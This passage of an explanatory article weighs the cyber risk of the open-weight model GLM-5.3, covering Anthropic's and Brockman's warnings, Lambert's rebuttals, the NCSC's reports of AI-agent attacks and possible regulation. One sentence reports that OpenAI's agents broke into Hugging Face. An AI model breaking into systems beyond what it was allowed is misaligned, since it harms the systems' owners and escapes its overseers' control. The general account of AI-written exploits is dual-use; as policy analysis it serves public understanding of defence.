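Another argument for open models is political and has little to do with security. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest reason to support them is to prevent a few companies from gaining too much power. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more of them. Nvidia sells the chips that many people use to run downloaded models, so Huang has a commercial interest in promoting open models, just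 as Anthropic has one in opposing them.

### What attackers gain

Anthropic's main objection is that nobody can undo the release. If Anthropic catches a customer using Claude to break into computers, it can close the account. But if a criminal does the same with a private copy of GLM-5.3, nobody can notice or stop it. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours a more cautious approach to open models in general.

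OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had made a similar argument on 17 August, before the weights were released. In a post that linked to GLM-5.3's launch page, he warned that open-weight models with cyber skills close to the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier. The break-in shows that a company can cause harm with a model whose weights it keeps private, though it doesn't make Brockman wrong about open weights.

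Some security researchers were already worried about GLM-5.2. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds most cybercriminals back, so a private AI agent that helps a little with many tasks could change their business more than one that excels at exploits. One person could supervise several agents as they break into a network, keep their access and spread to other machines. On this view, the most dangerous model is the best one that criminals can use in private, and in June that was not Mythos.

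About a week after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, some criminals were discussing it on Russian-language forums, according to Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint. But he also told Axios that many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs seen so far weren't very good. Most criminals wanted to use AI to attack on a much larger scale but didn't yet have the skill.

In July, the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3, which failed to run arbitrary code on any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* took this as a sign that "the alarm may exceed the threat". GLM-5.3 later made that reassurance out of date by succeeding on seven of the 41 flaws in the Japanese institute's test.

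This skill matters most after developers publish a fix and before users install it. When developers fix an open-source program, they usually publish the changed code, and an attacker can study the change to learn what was wrong. Many users take weeks to install the update. They used to be fairly safe during those weeks because writing an exploit took an expert a lot of work. If a cheap model can do that work, users have to update much faster.

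Even people who accept this may doubt that withholding one model would help. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argued in June that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors was "an unwinnable battle". It said governments should worry less about export bans and guardrails, and prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

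That world was still some way off in August, when GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits and far too big for an ordinary desktop computer. But the argument has some merit, because other developers were close behind Z.ai and would probably have released a similar model within months. A delay of a few months is still useful if people spend it repairing software. Whether that outweighs the benefits of a release to defenders depends mostly on how fast they can install the repairs, and Anthropic's figures on this aren't encouraging.

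### Attacks since the release

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, answered the warnings on 6 October. He agreed that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. But more than a month after the release, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He also argued that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no sudden jump in risk.

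Blanco, who summarised the post for Donweb, reports that by then nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. He also cites Lambert's observation that most known AI-assisted attacks on the public record are linked to closed models rather than open ones. Lambert admitted that he had a lot to learn about cybersecurity and that a real answer would take years.

The observation about closed models is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic and OpenAI can see how customers use their models, and they publish reports about the attackers they catch. The developer of a downloaded model has no record of how people use it. Investigators would normally learn which model an attacker had used only if they seized the attacker's computer or found traces of the model in the attack. So closed models would account for most of the publicly known cases even if attackers used open ones just as often.

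Lambert's broader point is stronger. If GLM-5.3 had let criminals shut down hospitals and power grids, people would have noticed the damage even without knowing which model was responsible. The quiet month was therefore good evidence against an immediate catastrophe. A gradual increase in ordinary break-ins could still have gone unnoticed, because victims often discover them late and may never report them.

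Two weeks after the post, developers and researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began to speak of "Black October". These included serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and in GitLab, a service for storing code. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his earlier view but was "nervous about it". He wrote that technology companies were having to work extra hard to keep their customers secure, but that this was still very different from public infrastructure going down. He conceded that "fine" was too mild a word for anyone who hadn't expected a period of turbulence.

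Lambert also describes a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Anthropic had reported a very similar demonstration with GLM-5.3, but Epoch AI, unlike Anthropic, doesn't sell a competing model. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site, and that finding an exploit is only one step in a longer process.

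Mowshowitz (2026), in the previous day's newsletter, *AI #192*, was more worried but agreed that there had been no major harm yet, because security testers and well-meaning hackers had carried out most of the important break-ins. Mowshowitz thought this was "borrowed time".

#### The British warnings in November

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the government agency that helps organisations defend their computers. On 3 November its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Developers were repairing hundreds of flaws in a single update, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used them, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

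Three weeks later the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were using security-testing software that lets AI agents look for weaknesses and exploit them. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of the attacks partly to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that some attacks took services offline, while others gave the attackers a foothold in a network for later use.

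The two warnings are compatible because they concern different flaws. Horne was talking about the flood of newly discovered vulnerabilities. The attacks the NCSC described on 24 November exploited familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten password key or an unprotected connection to a company's data, which an agent can find in minutes because it searches thoroughly and doesn't tire. The agency says that ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly everything it has seen, and that the attacks are noisy enough to detect easily.

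This gives Brockman's prediction some support, since attacks did speed up and open models played a part. The timing also fits, because Z.ai released the weights at the end of August and the rise began in September. But the NCSC doesn't name GLM-5.3 or any other model. It names six pieces of attack software, of which Artex was getting the most attention. Artex was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

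The nature of the attacks also makes GLM-5.3 a less likely cause. It stood out from earlier open models for its skill at writing exploits for difficult flaws, but an attacker doesn't need that skill to use a forgotten key. GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 could probably have done most of the same work. So could a closed model bought from an illegal reseller, and keeping weights private doesn't prevent such sales. Attackers were also using AI before the release. In the week of 14 August, researchers at the security company Dream reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents.

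The evidence up to late November therefore better supports Lambert's view of GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's view of the general direction. Cheap open models were helping attackers, but there was no public sign that this release had made a large difference. That could change quickly if attackers move from old weaknesses to recently repaired ones, where GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits would matter much more.

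### Government responses

In mid-August Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-source models as they caught up with closed ones. Axios gave no details about the possible rules.

The two measures the US government had already used against AI companies would have had little effect on GLM-5.3. The Entity List restricts what suppliers may send to Z.ai, but it doesn't stop Americans from downloading Z.ai's weights. The June 2026 order worked within hours because Anthropic ran every copy of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and could switch them off. Z.ai can't switch off copies of GLM-5.3 that other people have downloaded.

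A new rule could instead apply to companies that distribute or host the weights. Hugging Face and several of the largest cloud providers are American, so the US government could order them to remove a model. This would make GLM-5.3 harder to find and more expensive to use, which might put off less determined attackers. But it would affect law-abiding users first, and it couldn't remove copies that people had already saved or uploaded to sites in other countries. Such rules would work better if they applied before a developer published the weights, but the United States has no direct authority over a developer in Beijing.

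The clearest official American response to GLM-5.3 was CAISI's assessment on 17 September, almost three weeks after the weights came out. Defenders can use such a test to learn what to prepare for, but it can't restrict anyone's access. The British response was similar. The NCSC advised organisations to get the basics of security right, which would protect them whichever model an attacker used.

Z.ai presented the two-week delay as its own decision. The Concordia AI researcher took it as a sign that Chinese developers were becoming more sophisticated about the risks of open weights. But a company can easily drop a voluntary delay, especially if its competitors release their models without one.
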